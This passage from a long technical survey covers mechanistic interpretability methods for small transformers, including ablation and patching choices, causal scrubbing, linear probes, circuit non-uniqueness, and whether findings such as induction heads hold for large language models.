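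More general theorems compare any two transformers from a given class, so one could be the trained model and the other the claimed algorithm written as a transformer. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) shows that if two such models nearly agree on all inputs up to some length, they nearly agree at every length. For a one-layer model, the idea is to replace a long input with a shorter one that has almost the same proportions of each token among the positions that receive attention. Each model gives nearly the same output on the short input as on the long one, so a disagreement on the long input would also show up on the short one.

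The theorem applies to idealized transformers whose attention sharpens as inputs grow. The required length can be very large because its formula includes the sixth power of the vocabulary size divided by the square of the permitted error. With ten tokens and an error of 0.1, that factor alone is 100 million. Izzo and colleagues offer such bounds to show how the required length grows, not as a test length to use.

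In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn proved a similar result for models with any number of layers, fixed numerical precision and no position vectors. If two of these models agree exactly on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. In the proof, they describe the comparison as an automaton that reads one token at a time and never returns to a state it has left. If the models disagree on any string, they also disagree on one no longer than the automaton's longest chain of states. But nobody could check every string up to the lengths in question, because even at length 50, ten tokens give $10^{50}$ strings.

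A version of the theorem for random strings is closer to what a tester can do. If two models disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of random strings up to a sufficient length, they disagree on less than $3\varepsilon$ at any greater maximum length. The analysis also shows why longer test strings can be so useful. Suppose there are ten tokens, the longest chain has five steps, and only one token moves the automaton forward at each step. A random string of length 5 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the chain, while one of length 50 has a 57% chance. Henry and colleagues found the same advantage in training experiments, where a model could learn more from a few long strings than from many short ones.

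## Intervening on the model to tell apart algorithms with the same outputs

A proof that two models give the same output on every string doesn't show how each computes it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example using two networks of four noisy units each. In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a chain without feedback. Two steps after an input, both networks give each output with the same probability, so measuring only that output can't tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

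For a network with two unrecorded units, He and colleagues proved that recording the other units, for however long, reveals only the product of the two unrecorded units' reliabilities. Setting one of those two units to a chosen value distinguishes cases that look the same in the recordings.

Recording every number inside a small transformer doesn't show which of those numbers the later parts use. To find out, researchers change a component's output and see what happens to the model's answer.

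### What to put in a head's place

Removing a head's output means replacing it with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random.

The choice can make the same head look more or less important. In the four-letter task described earlier, suppose an induction head raises the logit of the correct letter by 5 and nothing else affects the logits. If ties are broken at random, the 72 inputs give these results:

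| Replacement for the head's output | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 |
| Zeros | 25% | 1.39 |
| Mean over all inputs | 25% | 1.39 |
| Mean over inputs that end in the same letter | 33% | 1.16 |
| Output on a random input | 25% | 3.77 |

Every letter is the answer equally often here, so the overall mean raises all four logits by 1.25 and has the same effect as zeros. The mean over inputs with the same last letter keeps some information, since the answer is never the last letter. A random input raises the loss the most because it makes the model confident in a letter that is wrong three times out of four.

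A large drop in performance after replacing a head's output shows that the answer depended on something the replacement lacked. If zero ablation lowers performance and mean ablation doesn't, the later parts of the model probably relied on a constant that the head writes, not on information from the input.

A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the model may use a head in normal operation even if removing it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate an attention layer in a large language model, a later layer often compensates.

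*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why ablation is easier to interpret in attention-only models. If the attention patterns are held fixed, removing a head does little more than remove its terms from the logits. In a model with feed-forward layers, removing a head can shift a neuron's input enough to break it, even if the head carried no useful information. However, with fixed patterns, this method misses the effect of heads that only change where others attend, such as the previous-token head.

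The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between whole explanations. A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to carry out a task, and researchers test it by replacing the signals outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits in pretrained language models. They measured how often the circuit that more closely matched the full model's output probabilities did worse on new inputs. For a task that involves completing a range of years, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling, 6.2% with means and 53.4% with zeros.

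Geng and colleagues always used resampling to measure performance on new inputs, which gives resampling an advantage in this comparison. But they also restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored better, and this reversed the ranking in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the replacements caused many of the errors.

### Patching two kinds of induction

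Patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, the donor, which the researcher chooses to differ in a particular way. It can distinguish the two methods of induction described earlier, which give the same output on every input but store different information. With a previous-token head, each position stores the letter before it, while with pointer arithmetic, the last position stores a pointer to the earlier copy of its letter.

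Take *c a d b a*, for which both methods give *d*, and use *a c d b a* as the donor. Run the model on the donor and save what the first-layer heads write. Then run it on *c a d b a* and insert the saved output at certain positions:

| Positions patched | Answer with a previous-token head | Answer with pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | *a* | *d* |
| 5 | *d* | *a* |

After the patch at positions 2 and 3, position 2 stores an *a* and position 3 stores a *c*. A model with a previous-token head therefore reads position 2 of the original input, which holds an *a*. The patch at position 5 doesn't affect this model, because a *b* comes before the last letter in both inputs. But in a model that uses pointer arithmetic, the patch at position 5 moves the pointer from position 2 to position 1, so the model reads position 2 instead of position 3.

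The new answer, *a*, is wrong for both the original input and the donor, whose correct answer is *c*. Damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this answer consistently across many such pairs. If neither patch changed the answer, the model would be using a different method or have a backup.

The result also depends on which run receives the patch. Noising inserts outputs from an altered input into a normal run, while denoising inserts normal outputs into a run on an altered input. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), noising finds every component of a chain in which all steps are necessary, while denoising finds only the last. For example, if the altered input had entirely different letters, restoring only the previous-token head's output wouldn't bring back the right answer, because the query and the copied letter would still come from the altered input.

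He and colleagues calculated how many interventions such claims need. Suppose a patch has the predicted effect with probability $\mu$, and a researcher wants to show that this probability exceeds $\tau$, with at most a chance $\alpha$ of wrongly saying so. The average number of trials is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 90\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, a patch that works 95% of the time needs at least 180 trials, and one that works 92% of the time needs about 1,260. The audits that He and colleagues ran on circuits took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of trials.

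### Replacing attention with the claimed pattern

If a claim specifies where a head attends, a researcher can replace the head's attention with exactly that pattern and leave everything else as it was. A common way to score the result is the share of the lost performance that the substitute recovers:

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

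Here $L$ is the loss with the head ablated, with the substitute in place, and in the original model.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood had trained two-layer attention-only transformers, which often had one previous-token head and one induction head. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with attention only to the previous position recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a substitute that attended to the first token and to tokens that followed an exact earlier match of the current token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

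The 99% result strongly supports the description of the previous-token head's attention. For the induction head, about a quarter of the effect is unexplained, so "attends to the token after an earlier match" is only an approximation. The test also doesn't check what either head writes, because both keep their learned OV circuits. Scherlis reports separately that the induction head copies tokens and also promotes some tokens with similar meanings.

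The share of the loss difference recovered depends on which ablation counts as 0%, and Scherlis doesn't specify one. In the four-letter example, resampling raises the loss to 3.77. If that loss counts as 0%, replacing the head's output with zeros would "recover" 64% of the difference, although zeros contain no information. Similarly, when Redwood tested an explanation of a model that checks brackets, the explanation recovered 72% of the loss difference, but the resulting loss of 1.22 was more than twice that of a constant guess.

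Replacing one head at a time also doesn't show whether the substitutes work together. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, set out rules for both individual and combined replacements. Their model has two layers, including feed-forward layers, and decides whether a logical formula can be true. They require the model's output to stay the same on nearly all inputs when a step of the claimed algorithm replaces the corresponding part of the model, and also when the algorithm replaces everything up to that point. The second requirement can fail even if the first holds, because small errors in successive steps can add up.

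### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Redwood developed *causal scrubbing* so that researchers would not have to design each ablation by hand. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each one needs. Everything that supposedly doesn't matter then receives a different input. If the claim is right, the model should do as well as before.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model was trained on ordinary text and had two induction heads. The researchers measured its loss after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text, leaving a difference of 0.053 to explain.

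Their initial hypothesis was the standard account. The queries and values of the induction heads come only from the token embeddings, and the keys come only from a previous-token head. To test it, they scrubbed everything else from the queries, keys and values, first separately and then together. They then revised the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
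|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the current text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
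| Also describe some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account did worst on queries. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, and their output changes the induction heads' query vectors. In the first layer, all copies of a token carry the same content, so the output of these heads is almost the same as if they attended only to the current position. This explains why the more specific claim about these heads still worked for queries.

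A complete account of the previous-token head would have to be detailed enough to cover its exceptions. For example, after an apostrophe split into two tokens, the head can skip the apostrophe and attend to the word before it. Redwood's last hypothesis divides positions into typical and atypical ones, and the researchers describe this division as clearly somewhat wrong.

The hypothesis with the highest score isn't necessarily the most informative. Leaving four heads intact recovered 91%, but that hypothesis doesn't specify how the heads work. The last hypothesis recovered 89% and could have failed in more ways. Because the researchers used the scores to guide their revisions, the 89% should be confirmed on new text, although a few revisions on a large data set probably didn't inflate it much.

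The 35% refutes the claim that the induction heads use only the inputs in the standard account, and the joint test showed this much more clearly than the separate tests did. It doesn't refute the basic mechanism of induction, since each part of the standard account recovered at least half of the difference on its own.

### A value can be present without being used

Researchers often look for a claimed algorithm's intermediate values inside a model by training a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a value from the model's internal vectors. If the probe works, the model contains the value in an accessible form but may not use it.

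Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on ten-layer transformers, which are much deeper than the models discussed so far. The input is a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$ and $B = 16$, the answer is 15 for both $D = 0$ and $D = 1$. Three models with different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out pairs of $N$ and $B$.

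The formula suggests that the model computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Probes at the position of the digit $D$ were consistent with this. They recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly in the earliest layer and explained 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$ at layer 2 (counting from 0), whereas a linear formula applied directly to $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 50%. But probes could also recover much of this information before training, so a probe's success is weak evidence about what the model learned to do.

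Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the position of $D$. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but extending the block to layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35.06%. The answer therefore depends mainly on what the output positions read in the early layers.

To find out what this connection carried, the researchers patched it in every layer with keys and values from donor inputs, each of which differed from the original input only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. If the connection carried $N/B^D$, all three kinds of donor should have affected the answer.

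| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | – |
| $B$ | 100% | – |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The connection passes on the requested digit position but no usable information about $N$ or $B$. This rules out the output positions reading a finished quotient from there. The model could still compute one elsewhere, but a search for a small set of sufficient connections found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ that meet at the output. These routes alone preserved 93.40% accuracy. Other sets of connections might also suffice, so this evidence is weaker than the patching result.

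Only an intervention distinguished the information in the model from its effect on the answer, as with the attention heads that predicted a bracket rule while counteracting it.

### Tests that cannot fail

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds for four tests before analyzing a model. The model has 104,448 parameters, two layers with four attention heads each, and feed-forward layers. It reads strings with three types of bracket and reports each bracket's type, the nesting depth, and whether the string has been valid so far.

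| What the test compares | Threshold | Same model | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | – |
| Weights after alignment (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching or removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Above 0.9995 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The last row covers two of the four tests. The model narrowly failed the test of behaviour and passed the other three, but McCann acknowledges that those passes mean little. The description being tested was the trained model itself, with some weights merged and labels added, so comparing its weights with the model's was bound to give zero error.

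The other two passes follow from calculus. Let $z$ be a component's normal output, $\bar z$ its mean, and $L$ the loss as a function of that output. McCann predicted the effect of replacing $z$ with $\bar z$ by adding up the gradient along the line between them:

$$L(\bar z)-L(z)=\int_0^1 \nabla L\big(z+s(\bar z-z)\big)\cdot(\bar z-z)\,ds$$

The left side is the measured effect and the right side is the prediction. They are equal for any smooth function, whatever the component does, so a correlation above 0.9995 shows only that 32 steps are enough to approximate the integral.

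An earlier version of the test, which used the gradient at a single point, could fail and did so, since its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five models. But it tested whether gradients can replace ablations, not whether the heads do what McCann labels them as doing. The test of behaviour doesn't address this either, because it compares the model's answers with the correct ones, and any other correct algorithm would miss the threshold by the same amount.

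McCann also tested whether the description of one model could predict the effects of components in models trained from other seeds. The correlations fell far short of 0.99, which refutes the claim that one description fits all the models component by component. The description could still be right for the model it came from.

McCann's explanation is that models with different seeds compute the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal vectors down into features, on one model and applied it to another, where it did worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation of the vectors, it explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the small models. This supports the claim that the models contain similar information, but doesn't by itself establish that they use it in the same way.

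A better way to test the labels would be to derive predictions from them that don't already follow from calculus. McCann identifies one first-layer head as a depth counter. If the head does count depth, replacing its output with its output on a string of a different depth should change the reported depth to match and leave the reported bracket type unchanged.

One can check whether a test can fail by running it on an explanation known to be wrong. For example, if swapping the labels of two heads doesn't change the score, the test doesn't depend on those labels.

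### Why several accounts can survive

More than one explanation can pass a test, even when the test can rule some explanations out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we replace everything outside a proposed circuit with zeros, $A$ alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does $B$ alone. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

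Interventions on single nodes do help. If $X$ is set to 1 and $A$ to 0, the full system still outputs 1 because of $B$, but the circuit that contains only $A$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 instead refutes the circuit that contains only $B$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full system under every intervention. A two-layer model with two induction heads could pose the same problem.

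Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched for such alternatives. They trained tiny feed-forward networks, without attention, on logical functions. In one network that computes the XOR of two bits, they found 85 circuits that reproduce the output perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or roughly 45,500 in total.

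They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They counted a match only if swapping internal values between inputs changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

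These results show that more than one account can pass an intervention test perfectly. But two bits have only four combinations, so each account had few chances to fail. A proposed algorithm for induction has to predict the effects of interventions on thousands of different sequences, which should exclude many more alternatives.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* explains why attention patterns can fail to show which algorithm a model uses. The two-layer models it studies have feed-forward layers and predict closing brackets. A matched pair no longer affects which bracket has to close next, so the model only needs the contributions of the two brackets in the pair to cancel. The paper proves that many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including one that gives every position equal weight. The second layer therefore doesn't have to focus on the last unmatched opening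 bracket, as one would naturally assume.

Models trained from 40 random initializations also had very different attention patterns, though all were at least 97% accurate. The average squared difference between their patterns on one string was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The constructions need the feed-forward layers to extract the answer from the mixture, so attention-only models may have less freedom in their attention patterns.

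How researchers extract and compare circuits can add further ambiguity. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two versions of a transformer, one of them with most weights set to zero, used the same attention heads. The overlap between their ten highest-scoring heads was large when a fixed rule decided ties and much smaller when chance decided them. A fixed rule can make two models look alike by choosing the same tied heads in both. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

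One reply is that extra constraints narrow the set of possible accounts, and there is good evidence for this. In the bracket study, fixing the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth reduced the average difference between attention patterns from more than 2 to 0.24. Méloux et al. found fewer accounts in networks that had to compute several functions at once, up to about four. He et al. tested every pair of the 144 heads in each of five language models that differed only in their seeds. In each model, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer on a name-completion task.

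Constraints still don't guarantee a single explanation. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, selecting for simplicity left several candidates. *FlyHack* (2026) studied a model of fly vision whose wiring follows that of a real fly. This wiring made rival claims easier to test, but the circuits that met the paper's criteria varied with the trained model and the way of describing them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that in pretrained language models, alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones.

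Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable when all the remaining explanations predict the same results for every input and intervention that matters. If their predictions differ for one of them, the researcher can test that case and eliminate at least one explanation.

### Models with a known algorithm

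A researcher can check the test on a model whose algorithm is known, where it should accept the true account and reject false ones. Tracr produces such models by compiling programs written in RASP into transformer weights. InterpBench is a collection of models trained to follow specified mechanisms, which makes them closer to ordinary trained models.

Geng and colleagues checked their scores on ten InterpBench models by comparing each known circuit with altered circuits of the same size. With resampling, the circuit that did worse on new inputs scored higher in at most 9.3% of these comparisons for any model. With zeros, this rate reached 77.2% for one model. For another, it was 71.7%, and the higher-scoring circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers than the circuits they outscored. A researcher who used zeros to test an account of that model would often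 have rejected the correct account for a much less accurate one.

AI systems can now write such models directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, the source of the multiplication model described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks without any training. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new inputs. The smallest fully accurate models had a median of 166 parameters.

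The study also tested whether people could understand these models from a short text. Opus 5.5 described each model in at most 200 words, and a new session of Opus rebuilt the model from that description. The rebuilt models were all 100% accurate, but any correct algorithm would be, so their size is more informative. On average, they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while models built without a description had 2,043 times as many. So the descriptions conveyed a good deal about the design, though similar size doesn't prove that the internal steps match.

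Models built by hand usually have fewer backup heads and less noise than trained ones, so a test that works on them may still fail on a trained model. A test that fails even on hand-built models is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. For induction, one could build two attention-only transformers, one with a previous-token head and one that uses pointer arithmetic, and add some random noise to the weights of both. Before using the two patches on *c a d b a* to interpret a trained model, one should check that their results correctly identify which algorithm each of these models uses.

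## Whether the result holds for other training runs and larger models

Suppose the two patches on *c a d b a* show that a trained model uses a previous-token head. That result describes one set of weights. To test whether transformers of this design learn induction this way, the researcher can train more of them and repeat the tests. Testing whether large language models do the same is harder, because most of the tests described so far can't be run in full on a large model.

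### Small design changes that replace the algorithm

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) studies how a model's design affects the way it counts. The task is to replace each token with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so *a b d d b b* becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The models have one attention head, no position vectors and a feed-forward layer, and every position can attend to the whole sequence. In the main experiments, sequences contain 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32.

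In one algorithm, relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with all the others. The number of matches ends up along a single direction of the resulting vector, so one neuron can extract it. In the other, inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer has a neuron for each token in the alphabet, which measures how much of that token is in the mixture attention produces.

A start marker at the beginning of the sequence can decide between the two. Suppose the current token occurs $h$ times, and the head gives equal scores to its copies and to the marker, and very low scores to everything else. After softmax, the marker's weight is

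$$\frac{1}{1+h},$$

which is 1/2 for one occurrence, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. The marker's vector is the same whichever token is being counted, so one neuron is enough. Without the marker, the weights on the ordinary tokens always sum to one, and a direction that all tokens share carries no information about the count. The count then shows only in the share of the current token's own vector, which points in a different direction for each of the 32 tokens.

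Behrens and colleagues proved that the following solutions exist when embeddings have at least 32 dimensions:

| Attention | Start marker | Hidden neurons | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With softmax | Yes | 1 | Relation-based |
| With softmax | No | 32 | Inventory-based |
| Without softmax | Yes or no | 1 | Relation-based |
| Fixed weights that ignore the tokens | No | 32 | Inventory-based |

The trained models largely followed this pattern. With softmax and no marker, accuracy approached 100% only when both the embedding size and the number of hidden neurons reached about 32. The claim that "the transformer counts by comparing tokens" could therefore be true of one model and false of another that differs only by a marker that carries no information about the input.

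Embedding size matters too. With fewer than 32 dimensions, the token vectors can't all be at right angles, so tokens affect each other's counts. Models without softmax tended to overcount at these sizes, though some still did well because counts are whole numbers and a small error doesn't change the answer. Softmax helps by suppressing the weak matches between different tokens. Behrens and colleagues built a perfect model with four-dimensional embeddings by hand, but none of their training runs produced it.

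Some designs allow both algorithms, for example a model with a marker and more than 32 hidden neurons. Behrens and colleagues examined how many independent directions the feed-forward layer reads in such models. One direction often dominated, as in relation-based counting, but there were also traces of the 32 directions that inventory-based counting requires. They leave open whether these models use one algorithm or a mixture, and patching could help answer this. Replacing the marker's contribution with its contribution for a token with a different count should make a model that uses relation-based counting output the new count.

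The model that counts distinct symbols registers each symbol with a particular attention head. This resembles keeping an inventory of symbols in neurons, which an attention-only transformer doesn't have.

Depth can also change the algorithm. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* compares two designs that both learn the name-completion task. In the model with one layer and two heads, the heads work in parallel. One raises the logits of both names in the sentence, and the other mainly raises the correct name's logit and lowers the incorrect name's. In the model with two layers of one head each, the second head depends on the first. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

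The first figure implies an accuracy near zero, although guessing at random between the two names would score 50%. The ablation makes the model answer wrongly almost every time, so it does more than remove information. It is good evidence that the second head's queries depend on the first layer, but weaker evidence about what information those queries get from it.

### How many training runs a claim needs

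Models with the same design can still differ. Wu and colleagues' account of how networks combine permutations did not fit 45 of their 100 networks. Li and colleagues trained bracket classifiers that fell into groups with different rules. McCann's description of one model failed to predict the effects of components in models trained from other seeds.

A single run is enough to show that a design *can* learn an algorithm. To say that it usually does, one needs a sample of runs. Suppose $n$ independent runs all turn out to use the same algorithm. With 95% confidence, the share of all such runs that use it is at least $0.05^{1/n}$:

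| Runs, all with the same algorithm | Minimum share at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

If five training runs all learn the same algorithm, that supports the claim that more than half of runs learn it, but no stronger claim. If one run in ten learns something else, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will show this, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

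For each type of attention, Behrens and colleagues trained five models at each of 196 combinations of embedding size and number of hidden neurons. They marked the combinations at which at least one of the five runs was perfect. This is the right standard for showing what a design can learn, but it doesn't show what a typical run learns. They examined relation-based counting most closely in the most accurate of their models with two hidden neurons, and less accurate runs may implement it less cleanly.

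*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about this kind of selection. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Someone who trains 20 transformers and publishes only the tidiest attention pattern makes a similar mistake. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. It also notes that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, so a researcher should run the same analysis on a transformer with random weights, where it ought to find nothing.

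Analyzing 59 tiny models by hand takes much more work than training them, so the practical solution is to work out the claim on a few models and then turn it into a test that a computer can run on the rest. Gross and colleagues could compute accuracy bounds for 151 models because their calculation uses only the weights. The two patches would be a sufficient test for induction.

The runs also have to differ in every factor the claim generalizes across. Fifty-nine runs with different seeds but the same learning rate and stopping point provide no evidence about other learning rates or longer training. If all the runs use the same data in the same order, they can't show whether that order matters.

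### Induction heads from two layers to forty

The induction head is the best evidence that we can learn about large models from tiny ones. Researchers first found it in two-layer attention-only transformers, and Olsson and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

In the small models, an induction head was a two-step mechanism that one could trace through the weights. This was much harder in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined the head by its behaviour instead. On a random sequence that repeats, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token. A head in a large model can meet this definition without using the two-step mechanism.

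"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the broader hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measures this ability as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Both changes occurred in models of every size with more than one layer, but not in one-layer models.

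The coincidence in timing is suggestive, but many other things could have changed in the same period. Except in a few experiments with a different data set, all the models also trained on the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture by adding the smeared keys described earlier, which make induction possible in a single layer:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma\, k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1},$$

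where $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and training sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 for each head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. The effect was larger in small models, so this experiment is less informative about large ones.

The most direct evidence came from ablations, which suggested that induction heads account for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. The team had no ablations for its largest models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and each ablation requires running the whole model, so ablating every head in a model 1,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

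For the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, the evidence is a few chosen examples. One head that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens also attended to the matching words when a text was repeated in another language. Another, on a task of labelling lines of text by their pattern, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern. These heads do more than literal copying, but the examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

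Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The finding that heads with this behaviour exist in large models and form early in training has carried over best. This is a success for work on small models, because nobody would have known to look for such heads without it. The claim that these heads explain most in-context learning is much less certain for large models. It is also less certain for fully trained models than for models in which the heads have just formed, because other mechanisms could take over later without changing the overall score.

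### Two heads or a large circuit for the same task

Name completion is less encouraging. A one-layer model with two heads solves the symbolic version perfectly. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, researchers had already found a much larger circuit for the English version, in which several classes of heads pass information along in multiple steps.

The study of the tiny model attributes the difference to training. It argues that a model trained to predict all kinds of text may develop an unnecessarily complex circuit, while a model trained on one task can learn a simpler one. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two cases also differ in other ways.

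The symbolic version of the task has six names, two sentence patterns and one position where the model must answer, whereas GPT-2 has to infer from the English words that a name should come next and which names are candidates. Some of GPT-2's additional heads may handle cases that never arise in the symbolic version.

The training data also differ. Every batch for the tiny model contained all 60 possible inputs, so no unseen inputs were left to test it on, and it could have scored perfectly by memorizing 60 answers. GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, where sentences like these are rare. A narrow training set can also produce heads that are useful only on that kind of data. This probably happened in the two-layer model trained on repeated blocks of letters, which copied the earliest instance of the next letter.

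The third difference is the architecture. The tiny model has a residual stream of eight numbers and no feed-forward layers or layer normalization. With only two heads, it couldn't have learned a large circuit even if training favoured one.

Training GPT-2's architecture on the 60 symbolic sequences alone could separate these explanations. If the resulting model still used many heads, the architecture would be enough to explain the larger circuit. Training a small model on name completion mixed with other tasks would also show whether it still learns the two-head solution.

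The result shows how little machinery the symbolic task requires, but it does not yet establish which machinery a language model uses. Comparing the size of the machinery in each case also depends on which components are counted. In each of the five language models they studied, He and colleagues found that a single pair of heads was enough to carry the answer, although other components may help prepare it.

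### What tiny models leave out

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives figures for several of the differences between tiny and large models. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 16 layers, completes nested brackets. They identified 26 contributing components and tested them by removing particular kinds of information from their outputs.

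Ten of the 26 components are feed-forward layers. Five of these help track which brackets are still open, and another helps turn the required bracket type into a closing bracket. An attention-only model has to do this with attention heads, if it can do it at all, so its algorithm may have no counterpart in a standard transformer.

Tiny models are usually trained on one task, but Pythia-1B learned to continue text of all kinds, which affects its score. It predicted the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions where one came next, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also valid there. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the correct one ranked first at 86% of positions. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism failed, because the model may have ranked another continuation higher.

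A larger model can also have more components that share a function. At one point in training, removing all eight first-layer heads together reduced the correct bracket's lead over an incorrect one by 2.80 logits, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.078. A researcher who ablated single heads would have concluded that none of them mattered. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33, so single-head ablation can lead to different conclusions at different points in the same run.

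On an artificial task, researchers can compute the correct answer, the best score that simple rules can reach, and sometimes the model's result on every possible input. They can do none of this on natural text, because many continuations are acceptable and nobody can write down the distribution the text comes from. Effects found on artificial inputs may also be weaker on natural ones. When Ji and colleagues removed the directions that encode the answer from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 34.1% on artificial strings, but only from 83.6% to 76.8% in natural contexts. The figures for natural contexts come from only 177 positions.

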